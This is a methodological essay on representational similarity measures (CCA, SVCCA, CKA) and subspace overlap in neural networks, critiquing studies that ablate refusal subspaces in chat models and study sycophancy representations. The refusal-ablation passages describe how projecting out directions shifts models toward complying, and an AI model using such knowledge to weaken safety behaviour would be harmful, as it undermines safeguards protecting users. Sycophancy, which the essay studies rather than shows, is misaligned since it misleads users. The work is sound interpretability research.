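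The same problem can partly affect smaller sets, because two large subspaces must share some dimensions. For example, two sets of 600 coordinates measured on 1,000 inputs have at least 201 canonical correlations equal to 1.

When the two sets together have fewer than n coordinates, the correlations are inflated but not perfect. For independent, normally distributed data, the column spaces are random subspaces of the (n − 1)-dimensional space, and the earlier formula for the closest pair of directions applies. With p coordinates in each set and c = p/(n − 1) up to one half,

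r₁ ≈ 2√(c(1 − c)).

The table gives the values for unrelated data. The third column divides the number of inputs by the coordinates of both sets together.

| Inputs | Coordinates in each set | Inputs per coordinate | First canonical correlation | Mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
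| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Johnstone also derives how much the first correlation varies between samples, which makes a significance test possible. For 1,000 inputs and 100 coordinates in each set, a first correlation of 0.59 is ordinary for unrelated data, while 0.61 is just significant at the 5% level. Johnstone's approximation works reasonably well with as few as five variables, but the approximation in traditional statistical software can be badly wrong with more than two or three.

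The first canonical correlation expected by chance depends on the number of variables in each set. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.58 for a set of 10 coordinates and a set of 250, compared with 0.87 for two sets of 250. The tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) therefore warns against using canonical correlations to choose between analyses with different numbers of variables. A wider layer can look more similar to a brain recording or another model just because it has more units.

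### How many inputs are enough

Helmer and colleagues studied the question with simulated data, for which they knew the true correlation and weights. They were interested in studies that relate brain scans to behaviour, which typically have about five people per variable, counting the variables on both sides. The first row of the table has this ratio, and unrelated data there give a canonical correlation of 0.60.

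With samples this small, the estimated correlations were too high. Cross-validation, which fits the weights on some of the data and measures the correlation on the rest, gave values that were too low by a similar amount. The weights were even less reliable, since the weight vectors from two small independent samples had an average cosine near zero. A researcher who interpreted them would describe a different pattern each time. In real brain and behaviour data, about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, but 20,000 were enough.

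The simulations also included partial least squares, a related method that maximises covariance instead of correlation. Its weights agreed fairly well between small samples but were far from the true ones. They tended to lie close to PC1, whatever the true association was. A method's weights can therefore agree closely between samples because it repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance instead of the true association.

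*Multivariate analytical approaches for investigating brain-behavior relationships* cites a recommendation of at least 50 samples per variable for CCA. Following this recommendation would take about 410,000 inputs for two layers of width 4,096, or 1,000 if we first reduce each layer to ten directions.

*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated an influential analysis that had used CCA to relate brain connectivity to symptoms of depression. The first two canonical correlations in the repeated analysis were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was significant in a permutation test, which compares the result with those from shuffled data, and both fell to about 0 on held-out data. The analysis had around 1.3 people per variable. At that ratio, two unrelated sets of variables of equal size would have a first canonical correlation of about 0.97. The procedure also selected 150 connectivity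 measures from about 30,000 because they correlated with symptoms in the same people, which inflated the result further.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Reducing each set before running CCA is the idea behind singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method computes the SVD of each layer's activations, keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, runs CCA on what remains, and averages the correlations:

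SVCCA = (1/min(m₁, m₂)) Σ rᵢ,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of directions kept. The first step removes faint noise and reduces the inflation. With 500 inputs and ten directions from each layer, unrelated data give a first correlation of about 0.28 instead of 1. A few directions were often enough to preserve what the network was doing. In a classifier of small images, the first 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

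Raghu and colleagues use an example to explain why the SVD is needed. Set A has 50 dimensions. Sets B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful information in C. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 both for A and B and for A and C, even though C contains much more useful information than B.

If the noise has low variance, the SVD reduces B to 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200. The average correlation with A is still 1 for both B and C, because the formula divides by the smaller number of directions. A reader can distinguish the two cases only if the paper also reports how many directions the SVD kept. The average correlation between B and C, however, rises from 50/200 = 0.25 before the reduction to 50/50 = 1 after it, ignoring chance correlations.

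The 99% rule is also ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to variance, which depends on the squared singular values, but the formula in its appendix applies the 99% threshold to the singular values themselves. In the four-prompt example, the singular values are 20, 10 and 2. The first two account for 99.2% of the sum of squares but only 94% of the plain sum, so the variance rule keeps two directions and the appendix formula keeps all three. With three, the directions span the data space and every correlation is 1.

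In language models with massive activations, a 99% variance threshold may keep only one direction, and SVCCA then reduces to a single correlation between the top components of the two representations.

SVCCA still gives equal weight to all the directions it keeps. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, known as projection-weighted CCA:

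PWCCA = Σ αᵢrᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|.

Here xⱼ is the j-th column of X, and hᵢ is the i-th canonical list from X, scaled to length 1. A correlation gets more weight if its list contributes strongly to the original coordinates.

In the example with eight prompts, length is ten times as strong as tone in both of A's coordinates, so the weights are 10/11 and 1/11 and the score is 0.96. Taking the weights from B's coordinates instead makes them equal and gives a score of 0.80. A paper that reports this measure therefore has to state which model the weights come from. Weighting also doesn't correct for having too few inputs, because the correlations are then all 1 and so is any weighted average of them.

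### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a useful score should not be invariant to every invertible linear map. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is invariant only to rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. Its linear form, for centred matrices, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write CKA and CCA in the same terms, which makes the difference clear. Let uᵢ and wⱼ be the left singular vectors of X and Y, and λᵢ and μⱼ their squared singular values. The mean squared canonical correlation is the subspace overlap in data space, which counts every squared dot product (uᵢᵀwⱼ)² equally. CKA adds weights:

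CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²).

For models A and B, CKA is 0.710. If B's second coordinate were unrelated to tone, CKA would be 0.707, while the mean canonical correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Length accounts for most of A's variance, so CKA depends little on whether the two models represent other features similarly.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer about 99% of the time, while no version of CCA did so more than about 15% of the time. This is strong evidence that high-variance directions identify a layer's depth in such networks. But the cases described earlier, in which a few images or a few coordinates determined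 the score, suggest that CKA often misses some of what two layers have in common.

### Errors in CKA with few inputs or few neurons

CKA is not automatically 1 when there are more coordinates than inputs, but it still rises when inputs are scarce. For unrelated activations with similar spectra, it is approximately

d_eff / (n + d_eff),

where d_eff is the effective dimension, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. If 4,096 directions have equal variance, 500 inputs give a CKA of 0.89 between two sets of pure noise, and 5,000 inputs still give 0.45. Activations dominated by a few directions have a much smaller effective dimension. At d_eff = 10, the value for 500 inputs is only 0.02.

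This inflation occurs because the usual formula compares every input with itself as well as with every other input. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, explain that these self-comparisons add spuriously large values. Leaving them out removes this bias from the numerator of CKA. But CKA is a ratio, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of it can be unbiased.

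A second bias appears when researchers record only some of the neurons, as they must in a brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular estimator that corrects for limited inputs can still take arbitrarily small values in this case, even when the two full populations are perfectly aligned. The estimator's denominator compares each set of recorded neurons with itself, so it includes every neuron paired with itself, which makes the denominator too large and the score too small. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for the limited sampling of both inputs and neurons.

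Kang and colleagues found that CKA and a truncated form of CCA that keeps ten directions per set both come out too low when few neurons are sampled. The leading singular vectors of a small sample of neurons deviate from those of the full population, and the ones with smaller singular values are the least accurate. The threshold effect described earlier for too few inputs also occurs with too few neurons.

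Extra coordinates raise the correlations in ordinary CCA because each one enlarges the column space and gives the search more combinations to try. Truncated CCA fixes the number of directions at ten, so adding neurons only improves the estimates of those directions. With too few neurons, the estimates are worse and the correlations are lower.

Sampling too few neurons can also reverse a ranking. Kang and colleagues compared two artificial models with an artificial brain. Model 1 matched the brain mainly on the brain's three strongest directions and Model 2 mainly on the next three, and Model 2 was more similar overall. With 200 inputs and only 30 sampled neurons, however, Model 1 scored higher, because the directions Model 2 shared with the brain were harder to estimate. They also developed a correction, which assumes the variances fall off as a power law. When they applied it to 20 of 103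 recorded neurons from monkey visual cortex, it raised the estimated similarity of the brain to a range of computer models. The true similarity for the whole brain area is unknown, so the artificial data are better evidence that the correction works.

Xiong and colleagues instead recommend a distance that researchers can estimate without bias. If S(X, Y) is the numerator of CKA, scaled by the numbers of inputs and neurons, the squared distance is

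CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y).

The variance of their estimate is at most a constant times CKD²ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. With n = 500 inputs and p = q = 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.022. The neurons contribute 0.020 of that, so adding neurons would tighten the bound far more than adding inputs. They don't calculate a sharp constant, so the formula is better for planning an experiment than for putting error bars on a result. The distance is also not capped at 1 and changes with the scale of the activations, which makes it harder to compare across layers.

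Researchers can record every coordinate in a language model, so they are usually short of inputs instead. The results about neurons matter if researchers select a small subset of coordinates before the comparison.

### Exact subspace matching

Averages such as SVCCA combine strong and weak agreement. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test based on matching groups of neurons. Two groups, one from each network, match exactly if their response vectors span the same subspace of data space. An approximate match allows each neuron's vector to lie outside the other group's span by up to a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The union of all the matches is the maximum match, and its size indicates how similar the layers are. In networks trained from different random starts, most convolutional layers had very low similarity by this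 measure.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objects that two networks can compute the same outputs without any match in their hidden layers. The paper's numerical example doesn't show this, because on the input (1, 1) the first network outputs (0, 0), but with the printed weights the second outputs (1, 1).

A different example shows that the objection is still correct. Suppose one network's hidden neurons respond with L + T and L − T, and another's with L + G and L − G. (Adding a constant to every response would keep them positive without changing the argument.) Averaging the two neurons' responses gives L in both networks, so the networks can produce identical outputs. But no neuron in either network lies in the span of the other's neurons, so there is no exact match. An approximate match would require a tolerance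 of 71% of a neuron's length. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0, which correctly describes one shared direction and one that differs.

Johnson also argues that two hidden layers with no match may still be isomorphic as vector spaces, and that we should then consider them identical. This standard is far too weak, because any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic. It would make every pair of ten-dimensional activation subspaces identical, even unrelated ones.

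### The first canonical correlation as a headline number

Some papers summarise a comparison by r₁ alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, call it "primary CCA" and use it, along with other scores, to compare how 23 language models represent sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs. For each model, they trained a classifier to detect sycophancy and selected the neurons it relied on, 42 to 101 per model. They kept the PCA directions that held 90% of the variance and ran CCA between every pair of models on 6,678 matched examples. They did this once with the neurons' activations and once with a measure of how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output.

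| | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First correlation, activations | 0.938 | 0.667 |
| First correlation, contributions | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Mean correlation, activations | 0.515 | 0.222 |
| Mean correlation, contributions | 0.648 | 0.233 |

The random neurons in the last column are sets of the same size as the selected ones. The main text prints 0.367 and 0.317 for their first correlations, but the appendix gives the higher values in both its table and its discussion. Neurons chosen without regard to sycophancy produce most of the first correlation, so 0.938 and 0.974 should not be read as near-perfect agreement about sycophancy. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* acknowledges this and treats the mean correlation as the stronger test.

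The random scores are probably high because all language models represent some obvious properties of a text, such as its length or topic, and almost any few dozen neurons carry some information about them. In the example with eight prompts, too, the first canonical correlation of 1 came entirely from length. The appendix suggests instead that CCA can find a strongly correlated pair between unrelated sets in a finite sample, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. With at most 101 coordinates per set and 6,678 independent examples, unrelated data would give a first correlation below 0.25. Chance could produce 0.667 only if the examples were so similar to one another that they counted as fewer than about 800 independent ones.

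The way the paper selected the neurons also favours a high first correlation. If the chosen neurons in each of two models can predict the same labels with a correlation of 0.95, the two predictions must correlate with each other at 0.80 or higher. The first canonical correlation can't be lower than that, unless the PCA step discarded part of what the predictions relied on. Two models could reach this value by using the same concept of sycophancy, or by using different cues that both happen to distinguish the sycophantic answers in this data set.

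Adding a coordinate to either set can raise r₁ but never lower it, because r₁ is a maximum over all combinations of coordinates. It is also the cosine of the smallest principal angle in data space, so it shares that angle's weakness of depending only on the best-matched pair of directions.

The mean correlation is more informative, but means must be compared carefully when the number of directions varies. In the activation data, the 90% rule kept two directions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 22 for Qwen3.5-27B. For any pair that includes the first model, the mean covers only two correlations, both between the best-matched directions available, while the mean for two larger sets includes many weaker matches. Plotting all the correlations for each pair alongside those for random neurons, reduced to the same number of directions, would show how many directions the models share beyond what random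 neurons would give.

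## Whether overlapping subspaces mean shared function

Researchers who find a high overlap between the subspaces of two behaviours usually want to conclude something about what the model does, for example that changing the activations behind one behaviour should change the other. This would follow if the model used the shared directions to produce both behaviours, but showing that it does takes evidence other than the overlap.

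### What removing a subspace does

Suppose we project behaviour A's subspace out of an activation h, leaving h − P_A h, and measure some output connected with behaviour B. Let g be the gradient of that output, which gives the change in the output per unit change in each coordinate. To first order,

change in B's output ≈ −gᵀP_A h.

B's subspace does not appear in this formula. It matters only if the second premise is true, meaning that g lies mostly inside that subspace.

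If A and B both occupy the plane of e₁ and e₂ but the output depends only on e₃, the overlap is 1 and removing A's plane has no effect on B. Removal can also have an effect when the overlap is 0. Suppose A occupies the plane of e₁ and e₂, and B occupies the plane of e₃ and e₄. If every activation for B's prompts has the value 5 along e₁, and the output rises by 2 for each unit of e₁, removing A's plane lowers B's output by 10 on every prompt. B's subspace doesn't include e₁ because centring subtracts this constant value.

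It is still reasonable to expect overlap to matter. If the cosine between two feature directions is c, adding δ along one changes the projection onto the other by cδ. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) builds on this idea to bound the error in a model's output after an intervention on a single feature. In its numerical example, errors were smaller when the features were less aligned.

Theoretical results on whether whole networks with similar representations also have similar functions seem to conflict, in large part because they define "function" differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks and show that representational and functional similarity can each occur without the other. For example, two networks with the same hidden activations but different output weights compute different things. *Bridging Functional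 and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but it defines function as the information that can be decoded from the activations. Under that definition, the two networks in the example would be functionally similar. Braun and colleagues also find that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task, so representational similarity may be better evidence about function in such networks.

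### Five categories of refusal

Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts but did not intervene on the shared directions. Sharma and colleagues measured overlap and also intervened, using requests that chat models tend to refuse. They had two language models generate 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. They presented each request with two different instructions, one urging the model to comply and one urging it to follow safety policies. The difference between the two last-token activations formed one row of the activation matrix. They used about 60 requests per category to estimate the subspaces and 20 as test prompts.

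All five categories involve the same decision, to refuse or comply. Sharma and colleagues measured it with a decision margin, the log-probability of the answer "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". They pooled the differences from all the categories, found the two principal components that correlated best with the margin, and projected them out. They took the two leading directions of what remained in each category as its subspace. They measured the overlaps by the mean squared cosine, then projected one category's subspace out of the model's activations and recorded the cross-effects, which are the resulting changes in the margin for the other categories.

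The table gives averages over pairs of categories. The self-overlap comes from bootstrap resamples, and the last row is the rank correlation between overlap and the size of the cross-effect.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the decision component, last 12 layers | 0.833 | 0.246 | 0.301 |
| Overlap without it, last 12 layers | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Overlap without it, eighth layer from the output | 0.538 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
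| Self-overlap, eighth layer from the output | 0.686 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Rank correlation with cross-effects, last 12 layers | 0.464 | 0.163 | 0.309 |

Every overlap is hundreds of times higher than the chance level for random planes, which is about 0.0005. Comparing against random planes is a weak test here, because all five categories used the same pair of instructions. Centring removes the average effect of switching between the instructions, but not how that effect varies between requests, and this variation could be similar for requests of any kind. Harmless requests under the same two instructions would have been a stricter baseline.

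Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces highly reproducible because the self-overlaps are also hundreds of times the chance level. But a self-overlap of 0.331 means two estimates of the same category's plane share only a third of their squared length. In Llama and Mistral, the 12-layer averages of the overlap between categories, 0.667 and 0.332, are about as high as this sampling error allows. That comparison mixes layer ranges, though, because the self-overlaps come from a single layer. At that layer, the overlap between categories is 78% of the self-overlap in Llama, 76% in Gemma and 92% in Mistral, so only Mistral's is close to the self-overlap. The self-overlaps are themselves uncertain, because a bootstrap on 60 rows with thousands of coordinates can err in either direction, and each resample also re-estimated the decision component, which was the same for all categories in the main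 comparison.

According to the paper, the shared decision component inflates the raw overlap, and removing it lowers the scores. But the average falls only in Llama, from 0.833 to 0.667, and rises slightly in Gemma and Mistral. Two planes that share a direction exactly have an overlap of at least 0.5, so the raw averages of 0.246 and 0.301 in Gemma and Mistral show that a typical pair of categories in these models did not share a direction exactly.

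### Overlap and cross-effects

Across the three models, the pooled rank correlation between overlap and cross-effect was 0.237 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.30), so overlap accounts for about 6% of the variation in cross-effect ranks. The interval is probably too narrow, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and the combinations of layer and ordered category pair are therefore not independent. The table lists 720 of these combinations, but the text says 960.

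Gemma's results at the eighth layer from the output help explain why the correlation is weak. When Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for deceptive requests, the margins changed as follows.

| Category tested | Overlap with deceptive requests | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.09 | −6.99 |
| Copyright | 0.37 | −7.25 |
| Against policy | 0.53 | −7.86 |
| Sexual content | 0.69 | −7.55 |

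The overlap varies almost eightfold, but the effects differ by no more than about 12%. In the other direction, removing the subspace for sexual content changed the margin for deceptive requests by only +1.03. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

The full tables cover 25 combinations of a category removed and a category tested. In Gemma and Mistral, the category removed accounts for about 99% of the variation in the effects. In Llama, it accounts for 31% and the category tested for 61%, leaving 8% for anything specific to the pair. Overlap is a property of the pair, so it could explain little of the variation in any of the three models.

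A second set of prompts, from existing jailbreak benchmarks, gave similar results in Gemma. The subspace for sexual content overlapped with every other category's subspace by 0.10 or less, but removing it lowered the margins of all the other categories by 3.7 to 4.0. The subspaces for "illegal goods" and "illegal" overlapped by 0.68, but removing either one changed the other category's margin by less than 1.

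The design itself could produce this pattern. Every category has the same measured output, so the gradient g may be similar for all of them. The intervention also sets the removed component to zero instead of its average. If the activations have a large average along those directions, removing it shifts the margin by a similar amount on every prompt, as in the example with the value 5 along e₁.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the decision component before measuring overlap but not before intervening, so the overlaps and the interventions refer to different subspaces. When they removed more decision components before measuring overlap and left the interventions unchanged, the correlation in Llama (this time an ordinary one) fell from 0.54 with one component removed to 0.43, 0.32 and 0.02 with two, three and four. They interpret the decline as a sign of removing too much. It could equally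 mean that overlap had been predictive because of the remaining decision signal.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the shared directions themselves. For deceptive requests and sexual content in Llama, they separated one direction shared by both categories from one private direction for each. Removing the shared direction changed both categories' margins by about 0.9, while removing the private direction for sexual content changed both by about 2.65. In this pair, the private direction for sexual content therefore affected the margin for deceptive requests more than the shared direction did.

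Sharma and colleagues agree that overlap alone doesn't predict the size of an effect. They propose a second factor, the angle between a category's subspace and the decision component, and expect smaller angles to go with larger effects. At the layer in the table, the angle doesn't rank the categories correctly either. In Gemma, deceptive requests were 75° from the decision component and had the second-largest effects, while harmful requests were 57° away and had the smallest. In Mistral, deceptive requests were the closest, at 35°, but removing their subspace changed the margins by only about 0.5. Removing the subspace for sexual content, which was 56° away, changed them by about 17.

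The evidence is stronger that the interventions were not selective. Averaged over the last 12 layers, removing a category's subspace changed that category's margin by 3.1 to 5.0 and the other categories' margins by 3.0 to 4.7. These effects were 147 to 319 times as large as those of removing random planes. But a random plane contains only about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so a plane of high-variance directions would have been a stricter control.

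### One, two or three directions

Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of directions removed, in one layer of Gemma.

| Directions removed | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

They chose two directions as a compromise between strength and selectivity. A single direction was the most selective, and adding a third increased the side effects without strengthening the effect on the category itself. How entangled the categories appear therefore depends partly on k. A fairer comparison would weaken the two- and three-direction interventions until each had the same effect on its own category as the single direction, then compare side effects.

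### Kinds of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ask whether sycophancy is one behaviour or several. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three described people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each of the other three. They then kept 50 directions for each kind of sycophancy.

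At layer 18, the closest directions were nearly parallel for all three kinds of sycophancy and held about 40% of the variance. The kinds differed mainly in directions with less variance. Of the 50 principal angles between warmth and conflict avoidance, 17 had a cosine above 0.9, compared with only 8 between approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Linear classifiers nevertheless separated the kinds perfectly, which is partly to be expected because each kind had one fixed system prompt. But accuracy was still 96.7% when only the situation suggested the kind.

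Part of the overlap may come from the subtraction, because anything peculiar to the neutral run enters all three sets of differences. If the parts of the activations specific to each system prompt were independent and equally variable, the shared subtraction alone would give any two sets of differences a correlation of 0.5. The nearly parallel directions could also reflect the switch from a neutral character to any strongly described one. Activations for a character who is not sycophantic would help separate these explanations.

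The kinds were most clearly separated at layer 18, but removing the directions had its largest effects at later layers. Jain and colleagues removed 32 directions at the last token and measured the change in the next-token prediction, on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Scores at layer 18 were between 0.0008 and 0.0025. The highest scores were 0.063 at layer 22, for warmth, and 0.044 at layer 26, for conflict avoidance.

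By contrast, adding eight directions to a run with the neutral prompt recovered 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval-seeking. The averages for warmth and conflict avoidance were 86% and 40%, but results varied so widely between situations that these averages are hard to interpret. The directions for approval-seeking were therefore enough to produce the behaviour, although the model could also produce it without them. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the representation. A simpler possibility is that later layers could have read the system prompt again after the directions had been removed from the last token, because the prompt was still in the context.

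### Language subspaces with a stronger control

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared language subspaces with random and high-variance directions. They ran four models on the same maths problems in eleven languages and built ten-dimensional language subspaces both from each language's average activation and, separately, from the differences in activation between translations of the same problem. For the high-variance control, they used the top ten principal components of all the activations, computed without language labels.

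Punglia and colleagues measured what share of the squared length of the difference between two translations lay inside each subspace. In R1-Distill, at the layer where the first method captured least, the two language subspaces captured 24.0% and 29.6%, and the high-variance control captured 26.5%. In the one layer of Qwen2.5 where they reported a test with random directions, 100 such directions captured only 2.8%. Comparing the subspaces with random directions alone would have made them look far more specific to language than they were.

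Removing the subspace built from language averages reduced the accuracy of an existing language classifier to 24–36% in three of the models. Removing the high-variance directions reduced it to 19–36%. A new classifier trained after the removal was at least 99.7% accurate in every setting, so plenty of information about language remained outside the subspaces.

Punglia and colleagues then used 37 configurations to change these components while Qwen2.5-7B was solving problems. Such interventions are based on the idea that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning.

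| | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Configuration with the most correct answers | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Configuration with the most answers meeting both criteria | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The second configuration seems to improve reasoning, but many of its answers are in the wrong language. Switching the prompt's worked examples and answer cue to Chinese was enough to raise accuracy by 3.4 points across nine other languages, and almost none of the answers were then in the question's language. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the intervention removed interference. The third configuration, which removed a single direction, did better on accuracy and answer language taken together, but Punglia and colleagues selected it on the same problems they used to evaluate it.

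### Effects that the unedited model does not produce

Even a large, specific effect may not show what the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the example of a small network whose hidden values for an input x are (x, 0, x), and whose output is twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value. If we run the network on x but swap in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x′, the second value becomes (x′ − x)/2 and the output becomes x′, as if we had swapped the third value. This happens because the direction combines the first value, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but is normally always zero. To detect the problem, the paper recommends removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, repeating the swap,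 and checking how much real activations vary along the remaining part.

Training a subspace to have an effect can also exaggerate its importance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace so that swapping its contents between two inputs changes the output as intended. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swapping these subspaces often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does. In one film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single learned direction had three times the effect of the whole activation. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the remaining directions must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as that of the whole activation. Training towards a target effect, instead of rewarding ever larger ones, removed most of the excess.

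Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find subspaces for months and arithmetic, then measured their overlap. Around layers 16 to 20, the overlap rose well above that of 1,000 random pairs. Using DAS first is sensible because it selects directions for their effect on the answer instead of their variance. Comparing the effect of swapping each learned subspace with that of swapping the whole activation would show whether training had inflated the subspace's effect.

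### Disruption without transfer

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* provides strong evidence for both premises. The answer subspaces of its two artificial languages nearly coincided (mean cosine 0.944), and removing one language's subspace while the model worked in the other lowered accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.989. Removing a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowered it by only 0.001. The intervention preserved the average activation, so a constant shift could not have caused the difference.

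But the two languages did not represent the same number in the same way. The cosine between activations for matching answers was 0.015. A classifier that learned to recognise sums equal to zero in one language was right 49% of the time in the other, where guessing would give 50%. When the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the cosine between matching answers rose to 0.843 and the classifier's accuracy in the other language rose to 78%, but the mean cosine between the subspaces was almost unchanged, at 0.924. Damage to a shared subspace can therefore disrupt both behaviours even when something learned for one does not carry over to the other, and you can't tell from the overlap whether it will carry over.

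### What geometry can show without an intervention

Principal angles strictly limit one kind of side effect. If we change an activation by a vector v inside A's subspace, the projection of v onto B's subspace has a length of at most cos θ₁ × ‖v‖, where θ₁ is the smallest angle. If θ₁ is 85°, this limit is 9% of the length of v. The overlap gives the average share of the squared length of a random change in one subspace that lies inside the other, which is 31% for a typical pair of refusal categories in Gemma at the eighth layer from the output.

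A small limit means that changing A barely alters the activation's coordinates in B's subspace at that layer. The behaviour may still change, because the output can depend on directions outside B's subspace and later layers can mix the two. A high overlap, judged against unrelated prompts and the self-overlap, identifies directions worth testing. To find out whether the model uses them requires intervening on them, using high-variance directions from the same layer as a control and measuring an output that can distinguish the two behaviours.
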